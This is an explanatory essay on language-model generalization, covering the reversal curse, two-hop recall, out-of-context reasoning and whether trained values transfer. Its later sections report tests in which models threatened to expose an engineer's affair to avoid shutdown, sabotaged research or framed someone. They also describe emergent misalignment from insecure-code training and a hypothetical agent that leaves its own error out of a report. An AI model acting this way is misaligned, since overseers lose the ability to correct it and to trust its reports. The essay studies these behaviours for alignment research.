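In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that future language models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. Gao posted two questions about this on Manifold, a forecasting site. The first was whether a model could, by 2026 and without written steps, add the atomic number of uranium to the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. The answer is 92 + 76, or 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got this right in all 128 attempts.

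This question is easier than a two-hop question because neither fact depends on the other. A model can look up both at once and then add them. Gao's second, harder question asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model has to work out 82 before it can recall that element 82 is lead. Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80 percent of the time with filler tokens and 20 percent without them. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time.

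Greenblatt concluded that the forecast was wrong and that both questions should resolve to yes. The evidence is very strong for the first question, but for the second it comes from only one model and depends on worked examples in the prompt, which the original question may not have allowed. Lead also seems to have been a lucky case. On a larger set of similar questions, Gemini 3 Pro named the right element 36 percent of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 7 percent of the time. When the models only had to give a sum, they scored 89 and 86 percent, respectively.

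### What models compute during filler tokens

It is not obvious why counting to 300 should help. Brauer and colleagues investigated this in July 2026 using large open models, whose internal activity they could record. They placed dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet between a question and its answer:

| Task | Model | Without filler (%) | With filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
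| Add two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21 | 24 |
| Add two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27 | 36 |
| Last letter of a two-hop answer | DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 |
| Last letter of a two-hop answer | Kimi K2 | 69 | 75 |
| Solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 61 |
| Solve a chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18 | 36 |

Dots worked about as well as numbers, so the model was not getting information from the filler itself. Numbers or letters in scrambled order helped less, and filler placed before the question did not help at all. Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, a newer version trained to reason, when the researchers suppressed its reasoning.

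Each filler token gives a model another place to compute and store intermediate results. The longest possible chain of steps stays the same, because every token passes through the same number of layers. The recordings support this. When DeepSeek V3 answered without filler, it worked through the equations layer by layer at the position of the answer. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order by layer, but across the positions of the dots.

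The researchers read these values by converting the activity at each layer into word probabilities, much as Yang and colleagues had done with Llama 2. When DeepSeek V3 added numbers from two facts, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it got the answer wrong, both numbers usually appeared but the sum did not, so in those cases the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

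To check that the model used these values, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the stored activity at the filler positions from one question to the other. This typically moved the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second. The model switched completely to the first question's answer 13 percent of the time.

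Size alone does not seem to produce this ability. Qwen 3 480B, another very large open model, improved only from 43 to 47 percent on the letter task and did not improve on addition. The study tested recall only of common knowledge, such as capital cities and atomic numbers, which the models had probably seen in many combinations, so it doesn't show that filler helps with invented facts.

### Tracing an answer back to training text

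Accuracy shows whether a model can answer a question, but not which training texts taught it to. Influence functions are a way to estimate this. They ask how much more or less probable an answer would be if the training data had contained an additional copy of a certain text. Retraining a large model for each text would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the effect from the trained model:

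influence ≈ g_answerᵀ H⁻¹ g_text

Here, g_text is a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to make the training text more probable, and g_answer is the same for the answer. H describes how sharply the training loss rises when the weights change, so its inverse gives more importance to weights that can change without raising the loss much. The influence is large and positive when similar weight changes make both the text and the answer more probable, and close to zero when the two depend on different weights.

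In the small model of two couples, training on "Alice → Bob" changes only the column of weights for reading "Alice", while answering "Bob → Alice" depends only on the column for reading "Bob". H doesn't connect the two columns either, so the fact has exactly zero influence on its reversal.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. The training texts that most influenced a smaller model's answer tended to share words with it, while those that most influenced a larger model's answer were more often related to it by theme. In larger models, texts in one language also had more influence on answers in another. This is some of the best evidence that models generalize more by meaning as they get larger.

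The same study found an exception involving the order of information. For the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", with the invented name Zorald Pfaff as the answer, training texts that mentioned the office before the name had consistently high influence, even when their wording differed. When Grosse and colleagues put the name first, influence dropped sharply, in some cases to near zero.

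To find where the remaining influence came from, they removed the words "first President of the Republic of Astrobia" from the reversed sentence. Its influence did not change, so the sentence had apparently made the name a little more probable without linking it to the office. They found a similar effect of order in translations between English and Mandarin, and the pattern held across model sizes.

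Berglund and colleagues cite this as evidence that the reversal curse also affects pretraining. They note that the method relies on several approximations, which they consider well justified, and that outsiders cannot examine the models. The method has different weaknesses from fine-tuning experiments, so it matters that both kinds of evidence agree.

The difference may arise because texts on the same theme can still train a model in the direction it needs, from description to name. A story about one first president, or a translation of that story, makes a name more likely after a description of an office. A reversed sentence is closer in meaning to the answer than either text, but it trains the model to predict a description from a name.

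### Facts that cross languages

More recent research suggests that whether a fact carries over between languages depends heavily on the training data. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on where and when invented people were born and died. They created two artificial "languages" by dividing sentence templates into two sets with no words in common, but used the same names, cities and years in both. They tested the models on facts that had appeared in only one language; other facts had appeared in both.

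Nearly all the models had about 2 million parameters. All the models recalled more than 99 percent of facts in the language they had learned them in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40 to 100 percent. One model transferred every birth year correctly but not every city.

The difference appeared early in training. Some models represented the same fact in similar ways in both languages, whereas others went through a phase in which sentences in the same language resembled each other more than sentences with the same meaning. Blum and colleagues measured this with a score:

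unification = average of sim(X, Y) ÷ sim(X, X)

X and Y are the model's representations of one fact in the two languages, and sim measures how similar they are. The denominator measures similarity between sentences in the same language. The score is close to 1 if changing the language makes little difference. Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language.

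Separate representations were more likely when the language of the text was a better clue to the answer. Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does, so a model can improve its early guesses by learning which language it is reading. Separate representations were also more likely when the model could more easily tell the languages apart, as it can with Greek and English, which use different alphabets.

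To test the first property, the researchers added new facts that made each city and year equally common in both languages. Transfer improved, even when no fact appeared in both languages. Adding the same facts in a way that increased the imbalance made transfer worse. The models were the same size throughout, so only the data could explain the change.

This is generalization beyond the wording of the training text, but it is easier than reversal. The question still gives the person and asks for the city, as the training sentence did, and the names are spelled the same way. The model has to treat two phrasings as equivalent, whereas reversal would require it to start from the city and find the person.

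### Size or training data?

The findings on scale look less contradictory when sorted by what differed between the models:

| Ability | What differed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing invented facts (GPT-3) | Size | None detected |
| First hop (Llama 2) | Mainly size | Improved |
| Second hop (Llama 2) | Mainly size | None |
| Two-hop questions without shortcuts (models of 2024) | Mainly size, within families | Small improvement |
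| Two-hop questions about well-known facts (GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro) | Size, data and training methods | Large improvement |
| Influence from related themes and other languages | Mainly size | Increased |
| Influence from reversed text | Mainly size | Stayed low |
| Using a fact in another language (small models) | Data | From 40 to 100 percent |

The biggest gain for large models came from comparing models that differed in more than size. Companies rarely disclose the size or training data of their leading models. Even within a model family, the larger models may have been trained on more text. A higher score on real-world facts is therefore not enough to tell whether size or data was responsible.

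Reverse questions have an additional problem, because a model can improve at them without any ability to reverse. Let k be the chance that a model learns a fact stated in its training data, r the share of facts that the data states in both orders, and v the chance that it can reverse a fact it learned in only one. If these chances are the same for every fact, its score on reverse questions is

k × (r + (1 − r) × v)

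Suppose v is 0, so the model never reverses anything. If k is 0.5 and r is 0.4, it still scores 20 percent. A larger model trained on the same data might learn more of it, raising k to 0.9 and the score to 36 percent. If better data also raises r to 0.8, the score reaches 72 percent, more than triple the original, even though v is still 0. Calderon and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 suggest that k does rise with size, since the larger models had stored many more facts.

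To avoid this problem, Berglund and colleagues suggest searching the training data of open models for facts that appear in only one order and testing the models on those. For such facts r is 0, so a correct answer would be much better evidence of reversal.

Greenblatt's test is less exposed to this problem because its questions combine facts that seldom appear together, but it can't fully rule out the influence of data. A model trained on more text has probably seen more sentences that refer to an element or a prizewinner indirectly, and the experiments on invented facts suggest that models need this kind of practice to make the second hop. The improvement shows that recent models can combine many familiar facts internally. The scores on natural facts don't show whether these models could do the same with two facts that each appeared in only one document.

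## Do statements about behaviour change how a model behaves?

Nearly every test so far has asked a model to state a fact. Text can also describe behaviour, and a model trained on it might recite the description, act on it, or both. "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" is a statement about behaviour, while a question followed by a German reply is an example of it. Training on the example teaches the behaviour directly because the model has to predict the German words, whereas training on the statement only teaches it to predict English words about German. A model that answers in German after training only on the statement has therefore gone beyond the wording of its training text.

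### Chatbots known only from descriptions

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. For example, Pangolin answered in German, Aardvark gave a country's international calling code, and Albatross answered incorrectly. The training text contained no examples of these chatbots' replies. Each test prompt named a chatbot and asked a question, and the model had to reply as that chatbot without writing out any reasoning. The researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the model has to draw on training documents that are not in its prompt.

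The researchers first trained the largest GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of one description per chatbot, and it replied correctly at most 6 percent of the time. It had scored 2 percent before this training, and they attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17 percent. Adding example replies from three other chatbots did not help without the paraphrases. Like the models trained on Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, these models needed varied text before they could use what they had learned.

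The paraphrases varied both the wording and the order. For example, "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" puts the behaviour before the name, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The later test of reversed instructions controlled the order and found that it made a large difference. The researchers had already suggested shuffling the order of items in training text to counter the reversal curse.

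When the training text included paraphrases and examples of the other chatbots, accuracy rose with model size in both the GPT-3 and Llama-1 families. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions about as well as the largest, so size mattered more for acting on a description than for reciting it. Some of the gain came from the larger models being better at the tasks themselves, since they also did better when the instructions were in the prompt. These models date from 2020 to early 2023, and the trend is now mainly of historical interest.

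In a harder version, the prompt named only the chatbot's maker, as in "Latent's AI assistant". The model had to combine a document linking Latent to Pangolin with another linking Pangolin to German. The best average score was 9 percent, but with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most questions. The German result is a partial exception to Balesni and colleagues' later finding that models cannot combine two wholly invented facts without writing out the steps, though it comes from one easy task out of seven.

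A description can also affect behaviour by way of later training. Berglund and colleagues took a Llama-1 model that had learned about the chatbots and trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The prompt asked Pangolin for a film review, and the score was

reward = sentiment + 10 × German

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1 and German is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. Within 500 steps, the model was replying in German 88 percent of the time, and its average reward reached 9.16. A control model, trained without the documents about Pangolin, never discovered the bonus and levelled off at 0.94. The description had made German replies likely enough for the model to try them and earn the reward. After this training, the model tended to reply in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot,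 so the habit no longer depended on the description that had started it.

### A fact that no document states

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained models on examples that together implied a fact but never stated it. In one experiment, they gave Paris the code name "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict its distance and direction from known cities. No single document identifies the city. One might give its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km, which places it on a large circle around Sydney. A distance from a second city narrows the location to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance usually rules one of them out.

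The researchers used about 5,000 such examples for each of five disguised cities. They varied the wording, added random errors to the distances, and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away. The loss covered only the reply, so the model was trained to predict distances and directions but never the city's name. When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, their ten trained models were right 56 percent of the time on average. A model that had identified the five cities, but not which code belonged to which, would score about 20 percent. The models also gave the right answer an average probability of 57 percent when asked to choose a city's local food from options that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

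These models could name a city without practice, while other models cannot name Alice after training on "Alice's husband is Bob". The researchers had no access to GPT-3.5's weights, but a likely reason for the difference is that the model already had a rich representation of Paris. The easiest way to predict thousands of distances may be to treat the code name much like "Paris", which would also make the city's name, country and food available. With Alice and Bob, the model has no familiar third entity to connect the new fact to.

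In another experiment, the models trained on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names, such as one that divides by three and rounds down, giving 6 for the input 19. They could then work from an output back to an input, although every training example went from input to output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models did not show the reversal curse here because the functions are simple rules rather than arbitrary links between new names, and because the models had already learned how to invert a function during pretraining.

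Models usually use stated facts better when the text is in the prompt, but here they did better after fine-tuning. When GPT-3.5 had up to 200 of the documents in its prompt and could not write out its reasoning, it essentially failed to identify the cities. Two hundred documents is far fewer than 5,000, but increasing the number from 10 to 200 made little or no difference. Fine-tuning seems better suited to combining many weak clues, although the researchers chose tasks that would show this ability and did not try to improve the prompts.

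GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. The two may differ in design and fine-tuning method as well as size, so the comparison is only weak evidence of an effect of scale. Both models were unreliable on the more complex tasks. In 2024, the researchers thought that models of the time probably could not infer facts this way in situations that matter for safety.

### Why valid and false inferences come together

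A model that goes beyond its training text can also make unsupported inferences. Suppose the text states that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. It is reasonable to guess that Raul speaks French. But if the text states that Alice lives in France and programs in Java, and that Raul lives in France, it gives no reason to think that Raul programs in Java. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that models tend to make both inferences.

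The experiments used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on statements about invented people. Each experiment paired five values of one attribute with five values of another, such as five cities with five languages. The training text gave both attributes for 20 percent of the people and only the first for the rest, and the models then had to supply the missing one. Statements and questions all went from the person to the attribute, so the models did not have to reverse any facts.

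The score was the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, with 0 for first place. Models scored an almost perfect 0.00 to 0.13 on real pairs of cities and languages. The researchers also tried four kinds of arbitrary pairing, such as sports with types of music or cities with the wrong languages. A model that knew only which five candidates were of the right type would average 2. The average was below 2 in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and arbitrary pairing, and as low as 0.2 in some. In a few others, the models had learned little or nothing. For example, Qwen-2-7B averaged 4.55 on cities with the wrong languages, about the same as random guessing among all ten candidates. Models therefore learn false associations less dependably than true ones, perhaps because the true ones agree with what they learned in pretraining, but as few as four examples of each pairing could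 be enough to learn either kind.

Huang and colleagues explain both results by a preference for simple weights, which Ma and colleagues also used to explain how identity sentences help with reversal. In a simplified version, the columns of the weight matrix stand for reading "Alice" and "Raul", and the rows for predicting "France" and "Java". Training puts a 1 in three of the four entries. As in the earlier example with Alice and Bob, the matrix has the smallest nuclear norm when the fourth entry, Raul's score for Java, is also 1, so the simplest matrix links Raul to Java too.

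Replacing "Java" with "French" would not change the calculation, because nothing in it represents why two attributes go together. The calculation does depend on the network's design. A one-layer transformer whose weights are the product of two trained matrices could make these inferences, but a version with the two merged into a single matrix could not.

The same tendency could affect behaviour. If two traits often appear together in training text, a model that acquires one may also acquire the other, even if there is no good reason to link them.

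### Teaching values through advice, documents and stories

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one test, a model working as an office agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, threatened to reveal the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training meant to prevent such behaviour.

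They think the behaviour arose from a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar setting, the model may have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction about AIs often goes. As evidence, they point out that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

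The researchers first tried training on examples of good conduct in situations like the test. They had Claude write thousands of dilemmas and kept the responses in which it did nothing wrong. In a second version, temporary instructions encouraged Claude to discuss its ethical reasons as it responded, and the researchers removed these instructions before training. A third set of examples was quite different. In these chats, a user faces a dilemma and asks for help, and Claude gives thoughtful advice. The table shows how often Sonnet 4 then misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

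| Added training text | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Dilemmas like the test, good conduct only | 30 | 15 |
| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasons | About 30 | About 3 |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 | About 1 |
| Advice to users | 3 | About 1 |

Kutasov and colleagues give the last figure as zero in their introduction, but their comparison with a weaker version of the advice chats implies a rate of about 1 percent.

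The model trained on the advice chats also had the best overall score on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it on the audit. Among released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not. These two models differ in many other ways, so the audit of the experimental models is better evidence.

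One reason for the poor carry-over may be that a model can do well on dilemmas like the test by learning to recognize a familiar kind of trap. The advice chats look nothing like the test. The dilemma belongs to someone else and the model has no tools, so it can learn less from surface features. Kutasov and colleagues also think that training on good conduct alone is often insufficient, and found it more effective to have the model explain in its responses why one action is better than another.

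Their results suggest that the reasons mattered more than the format. After drafting each piece of advice, Claude rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a detailed description of the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, higher than after training on the plainest of the dilemmas that resembled the test, so the advice format alone did little. The researchers did not rewrite the responses to the dilemmas in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the advantage on the audit came from the unfamiliar situation and how much from better responses.

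The advice chats mix statements and examples, because giving advice is a form of conduct and the advice states what is right and why. Documents about the constitution come closer to pure statements. Claude wrote them as blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other kinds of document, with several thousand subtypes, so the wording varied widely, though the researchers did not test the effect of order. They also had Claude write fictional stories about AIs that behave well. These are third-person examples of conduct, often with the character's reasons, and most had nothing to do with blackmail.

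A large set of these documents, with an emphasis on the stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Because the constitution does not directly cover blackmail scenarios, the model had to apply what it had learned to a new kind of case. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers wrote many of these stories to show good mental health, such as staying calm in a difficult conversation, but they do not know whether this mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

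They also compared formats by turning each document into a chat with the same information, in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers. The documents were better at teaching the model what the constitution contains. Slocum and colleagues had found something similar with false facts. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model that the assistant makes things up. The formats' results were closer on open-ended questions about values, which depend more on behaviour.

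The evidence offered against the idea that the models merely memorized the constitution is that those that recalled it best also tended to give better answers to open-ended questions and resort to blackmail less often. This is suggestive, but training on more documents would probably improve all three, even if recall had no effect on behaviour. The models also answered "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" differently, and the difference persisted in Opus 4.5, so a model can evidently learn a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

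### How well alignment training carries over

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much weaker effects. Midtraining is additional training on documents after the main pretraining and before a model learns to act as an assistant. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents. This effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. It also did not extend to more realistic tests of chats and agents, where models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about badly behaved ones.

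Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning and that the model kept improving. But they used reinforcement learning to make the model harmless, which would tend to reinforce the same values, whereas OpenAI trained its model to reason. The documents also differed, as Anthropic's researchers refined theirs repeatedly and used more than 300 million tokens of them in some experiments. Either difference could explain the disagreement, and OpenAI describes its findings as early negative results that may not apply to other kinds of midtraining.

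Anthropic's latest internal assessment is also cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies Claude's internals and increasingly investigates real cases of unwanted behaviour, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. The claim comes from a post about research plans and is a general judgement, not the result of a single experiment. It is compatible with "Teaching Claude Why", where the most obvious training method generalized poorly and the researchers got their best results only after trying many versions of the training text.

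### Narrow training with broad effects

The effects of training can also spread much further than developers want. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The training text consists of examples of conduct, and nothing in it states that the model is malicious or should harm anyone. Each example gives a request and then the response, so the model is trained in the same direction as it is tested.

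*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect with bad advice as well as bad code, and traced it to internal features linked to particular personas. On this account, training on bad code strengthens the model's representation of a character who would write it, and that character also gives bad answers to other questions. This resembles the false inferences in Huang and colleagues' experiments, since the model extends an association from one trait to others. Kutasov and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they use stories to make the model more likely to expect AI characters to behave well.

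The misbehaviour was easy to reverse in a model trained on insecure code. Fine-tuning on a small number of correct responses suppressed it, even when the responses came from a different domain. Narrow training on good conduct carried over here, unlike the training on dilemmas in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment. However, the model had only recently acquired the bad behaviour, and the researchers warn that light fine-tuning may not remove other kinds of misalignment. GPT-4o also became slightly incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on harmless text written by people.

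Emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, so a model may answer one unrelated question badly and another normally. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity as it read each test question to partly predict how well aligned its answers would be after narrow fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning changed the network's activity in similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions. Changing the learning schedule did not produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned on other questions.

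## What do limits on facts imply for trained values?

The experiments on values had mixed results, and none gave a model a real opportunity to do serious harm. How people expect a model to act with such an opportunity depends partly on how they think models learn. The reversal curse counts against one step in a common hopeful argument.

### The hopeful argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

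1. Larger models generalize along more abstract features, so what they learn depends more on what a text means and less on its wording.
2. Training teaches values as features of this kind. A model trained to be honest learns the general idea of honesty rather than a list of honest replies.
3. The values will therefore guide the model's conduct in situations unlike any in its training.

Grosse and colleagues found that larger models draw more on texts with related themes, which gives the first premise some support. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a post from Goodfire AI, rejects the overall argument but describes it as an intuition that many people share. These people expect a model that acts on human values in training to keep doing so elsewhere, and increasingly so as models improve, "for all the same reasons that make this work with capabilities".

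Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, defends a more cautious version. Pretraining on human text gives a model concepts such as honesty early on, and Carlsmith thinks this makes it "more likely that these human-like concepts end up structuring AI motivations". Evolution, by contrast, could not make early humans care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. Carlsmith also points out that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. On his view, anyone who counts bad incidents as evidence that alignment is hard should also take this good behaviour into account.

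Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand honesty without being motivated by it, and finds it plausible that current methods produce strange, inhuman motivations. But he hopes such a model could still be safe. Suppose it cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The model could be safe if the two concepts also agree on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. An earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, defines "dangerous inputs" as contexts where the model could successfully go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown.

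Even if a model has learned honesty as an abstract feature, the conclusion follows only if something in the new situation activates that feature and connects it to the right action. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says it is quite clear that models have features for abstract qualities such as ethics and harmlessness, but that it is hard to tell what a given round of training teaches.

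### The objection

In the controlled tests on GPT-3, training on a fact in one order had no detectable effect on the model's recall of it in the other order, although both orders mean the same thing. Recall depended on the cue. If trained values depend on cues in the same way, a model might act honestly when the text resembles its training but not when a situation calls for honesty in an unfamiliar way.

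Leo Gao, who made the 2023 forecast about combining facts, raised a similar doubt in the discussion after Berglund and colleagues posted their paper's introduction online. He thought it equally plausible that a model has, instead of a single feature for truth, one circuit for "this text makes a claim that is incorrect" and an unrelated one for "this text has the wrong answer selected". Similarly, a model might separately represent cheerful text, descriptions of happy people and actions that would make people happy, with no general feature for human happiness.

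Gao compared this to a database that keeps a copy of a family's address in each member's record instead of storing it once. If someone corrects one copy, the others stay wrong. A value stored this way could change in the contexts that training covers and stay the same elsewhere.

Gao thought that future systems told that A is B would probably also know that B is A, perhaps because of a sudden change with scale or a new algorithm. Gao therefore warned against safety methods that work only because current models store facts separately.

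The objection refutes the claim that training always transfers between texts with the same meaning, since one counterexample is enough. It is weaker against the claim that values usually transfer, and a cautious version of the hopeful argument depends only on that claim.

### A deep failure or an ordinary lookup?

How much weight the objection deserves depends partly on what kind of failure the reversal curse is, and people disagreed about this from the start. In September 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, called it "a clear, sharp failure in reasoning". He had argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that such networks would fail to generalize universal relationships freely because they lack explicit variables, which are placeholders that let a rule apply to whatever fills them. He traced the criticism back to a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon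 Pylyshyn, who held that anyone who can think of *a* in relation to *b* can also think of *b* in relation to *a*. Marcus concluded that the field needed new ideas, perhaps including a combination of neural networks and symbolic systems.

If language models fail to reverse facts because they lack built-in variables, we should expect similar failures with values, since "report your errors" is also a rule that has to apply to cases nobody listed in advance. However, some of Kim and colleagues' transformers learned to reverse facts about families without built-in variables. The missing variables therefore can't be the whole explanation, although those models were small and had a great deal of related information to learn from.

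Neel Nanda (2023), who studies how neural networks work internally, found the result unsurprising. He suggested that a model stores the name of Tom Cruise's mother in an "asymmetric look-up table". Early layers copy information about "Tom" to the position of "Cruise", where a neuron responds to the combination and makes "Mary" more likely as the next word, followed by "Lee" and "Pfeiffer". Getting from the mother to the son requires a separate entry, which this mechanism doesn't create. On this reading, the failure is evidence about how models store arbitrary links between names, and is relevant to values only to the extent that models store values in the same way.

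The pseudonymous writer Gwern questioned whether the reversal curse mattered. If a model falls short of a logical ideal but loses nothing in practice, the ideal may be wrong. Hardly anyone asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, and if people started to care, the answer would appear in training data. Reversing everything would also be a mistake, because "A mothered B" does not mean that B mothered A. A model would have to learn which relations it can reverse, and this may not be worth the effort.

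Owain Evans, who led the research on the reversal curse, agreed with much of this but replied that someone using a model for new scientific work may need facts that are recent or underrated and so appear rarely in its training data. The same point applies to a model's values, because they may matter most in situations that people have seldom written about.

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026), Evans still describes the reversal curse as "a fundamental limitation" of autoregressive models, but calls Greenblatt's results on two-hop and three-hop questions a notable update on earlier work. Evans has also said that reversal itself is less interesting than the general question of which conclusions models draw from their training data.

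Researchers have been poor at predicting what models will generalize from training. Some were surprised that models could not reverse a simple fact. In a 2024 interview, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans recalled asking alignment researchers in advance whether models could work out unstated facts from scattered examples, as models later did when they identified Paris from examples that used only a code name. For most of the results, the researchers said no. Intuition about what should transfer is therefore weak evidence for either side.

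### An unreported error

An example can show where a trained value might fail. Suppose a company trains a model on the sentence "An honest assistant reports its own errors" and on paraphrases that keep the same order. Later, the model works as an office agent and adds up a year's sales from twelve monthly files. Its log, which is still in the prompt, shows that it never loaded the March file. A manager thanks it for the total and asks for a two-sentence summary for the board, and nobody mentions honesty or errors.

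To act on what it learned, the model has to do four things:

1. notice that the total leaves out March
2. recognize the omission as its own error
3. recall that an honest assistant reports such errors
4. apply this to itself and mention March in the summary

The first two steps use information in the prompt. In the third, the model has to recall something from its weights, starting from an unfamiliar cue. The training sentence mentions an honest assistant first, then the action ("reports"), then the circumstance ("errors"). In the office, the model starts from the circumstance and has to recall the action.

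The closest parallel is Berglund and colleagues' experiment with instructions, which models could follow only if the training text had put the question before the answer. By analogy, a training sentence about values might work better if it puts the situation before the behavior, as in "After making an error, an honest assistant reports it."

Changing the order would not remove all of the difficulty, because the prompt never uses the word "error". Unless the model writes the word, it has to form the idea internally and use it to start the third step, like the bridge entity in a two-hop question. This should be easier than using an invented bridge entity, because errors are a familiar topic, but Llama 3 8B usually failed to answer directly even when the bridge entity was real, such as Scala.

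The fourth step can fail separately. Kutasov and colleagues' models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, so a model may know what an honest assistant does without applying that description to itself.

### A value is used in many contexts

The office example assumes that the model learned honesty from a sentence. But a model also learns it from many conversations in which it gives honest answers, so honesty may be more like a habit than a stored fact. A model can act on a habit without recalling a rule, so the third step might be unnecessary.

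Emergent misalignment is evidence that dispositions can spread much further than facts. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* (2026), Evans suggests why training on insecure code can change a model's whole character. The pretraining text has few examples of an assistant that sabotages code but is kind and honest about everything else, so it is easier for the model to become generally bad. The effect was stronger in more capable models, perhaps because weaker ones did not understand why secretly giving a user unsafe code is wrong. Evans stresses that nobody has a full explanation.

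If bad traits spread together, good ones might too. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that advanced AI will probably be fatal, allow for this. On their website's page *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they call the finding "a positive update, albeit a minor one". They think it suggests that, before AI becomes dangerously capable, relatively weak AIs may be more useful than they had expected.

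This is probably the best reply to the objection, but the disposition that spreads may not be the one the developers wanted. Evans gives the example of models that Anthropic trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure their dangerous abilities. The company wanted them to be purely helpful, but they had some malicious tendencies of their own. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, found a related problem in reward models, which score other models' answers during training. They tested how reward models generalize across 69 changes between training and test data. By default, the reward models favoured certain personas instead of learning to judge whether an answer followed instructions.

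Training across many contexts also has to include the relevant kinds of context. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that dividing cases into those inside and outside the training data is too crude, because generalization depends on how far outside a case lies and in what ways. A thousand chats in which a model admits a wrong answer after a user points it out may do little to make it admit an error that nobody else has noticed.

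### The details of the situation are in the prompt

Models can usually reverse a fact that appears in their prompt, and a model facing a real decision has the details of the situation in its context. The office agent can read its log, compare the eleven files with the twelve months, and work out what went wrong, regardless of the order in which the log presents the information.

But models can reverse a fact in context because the prompt contains both halves of it. Here, the prompt contains only the situation, and the value is stored in the weights. The reply therefore applies to the first two steps of the example but not the third.

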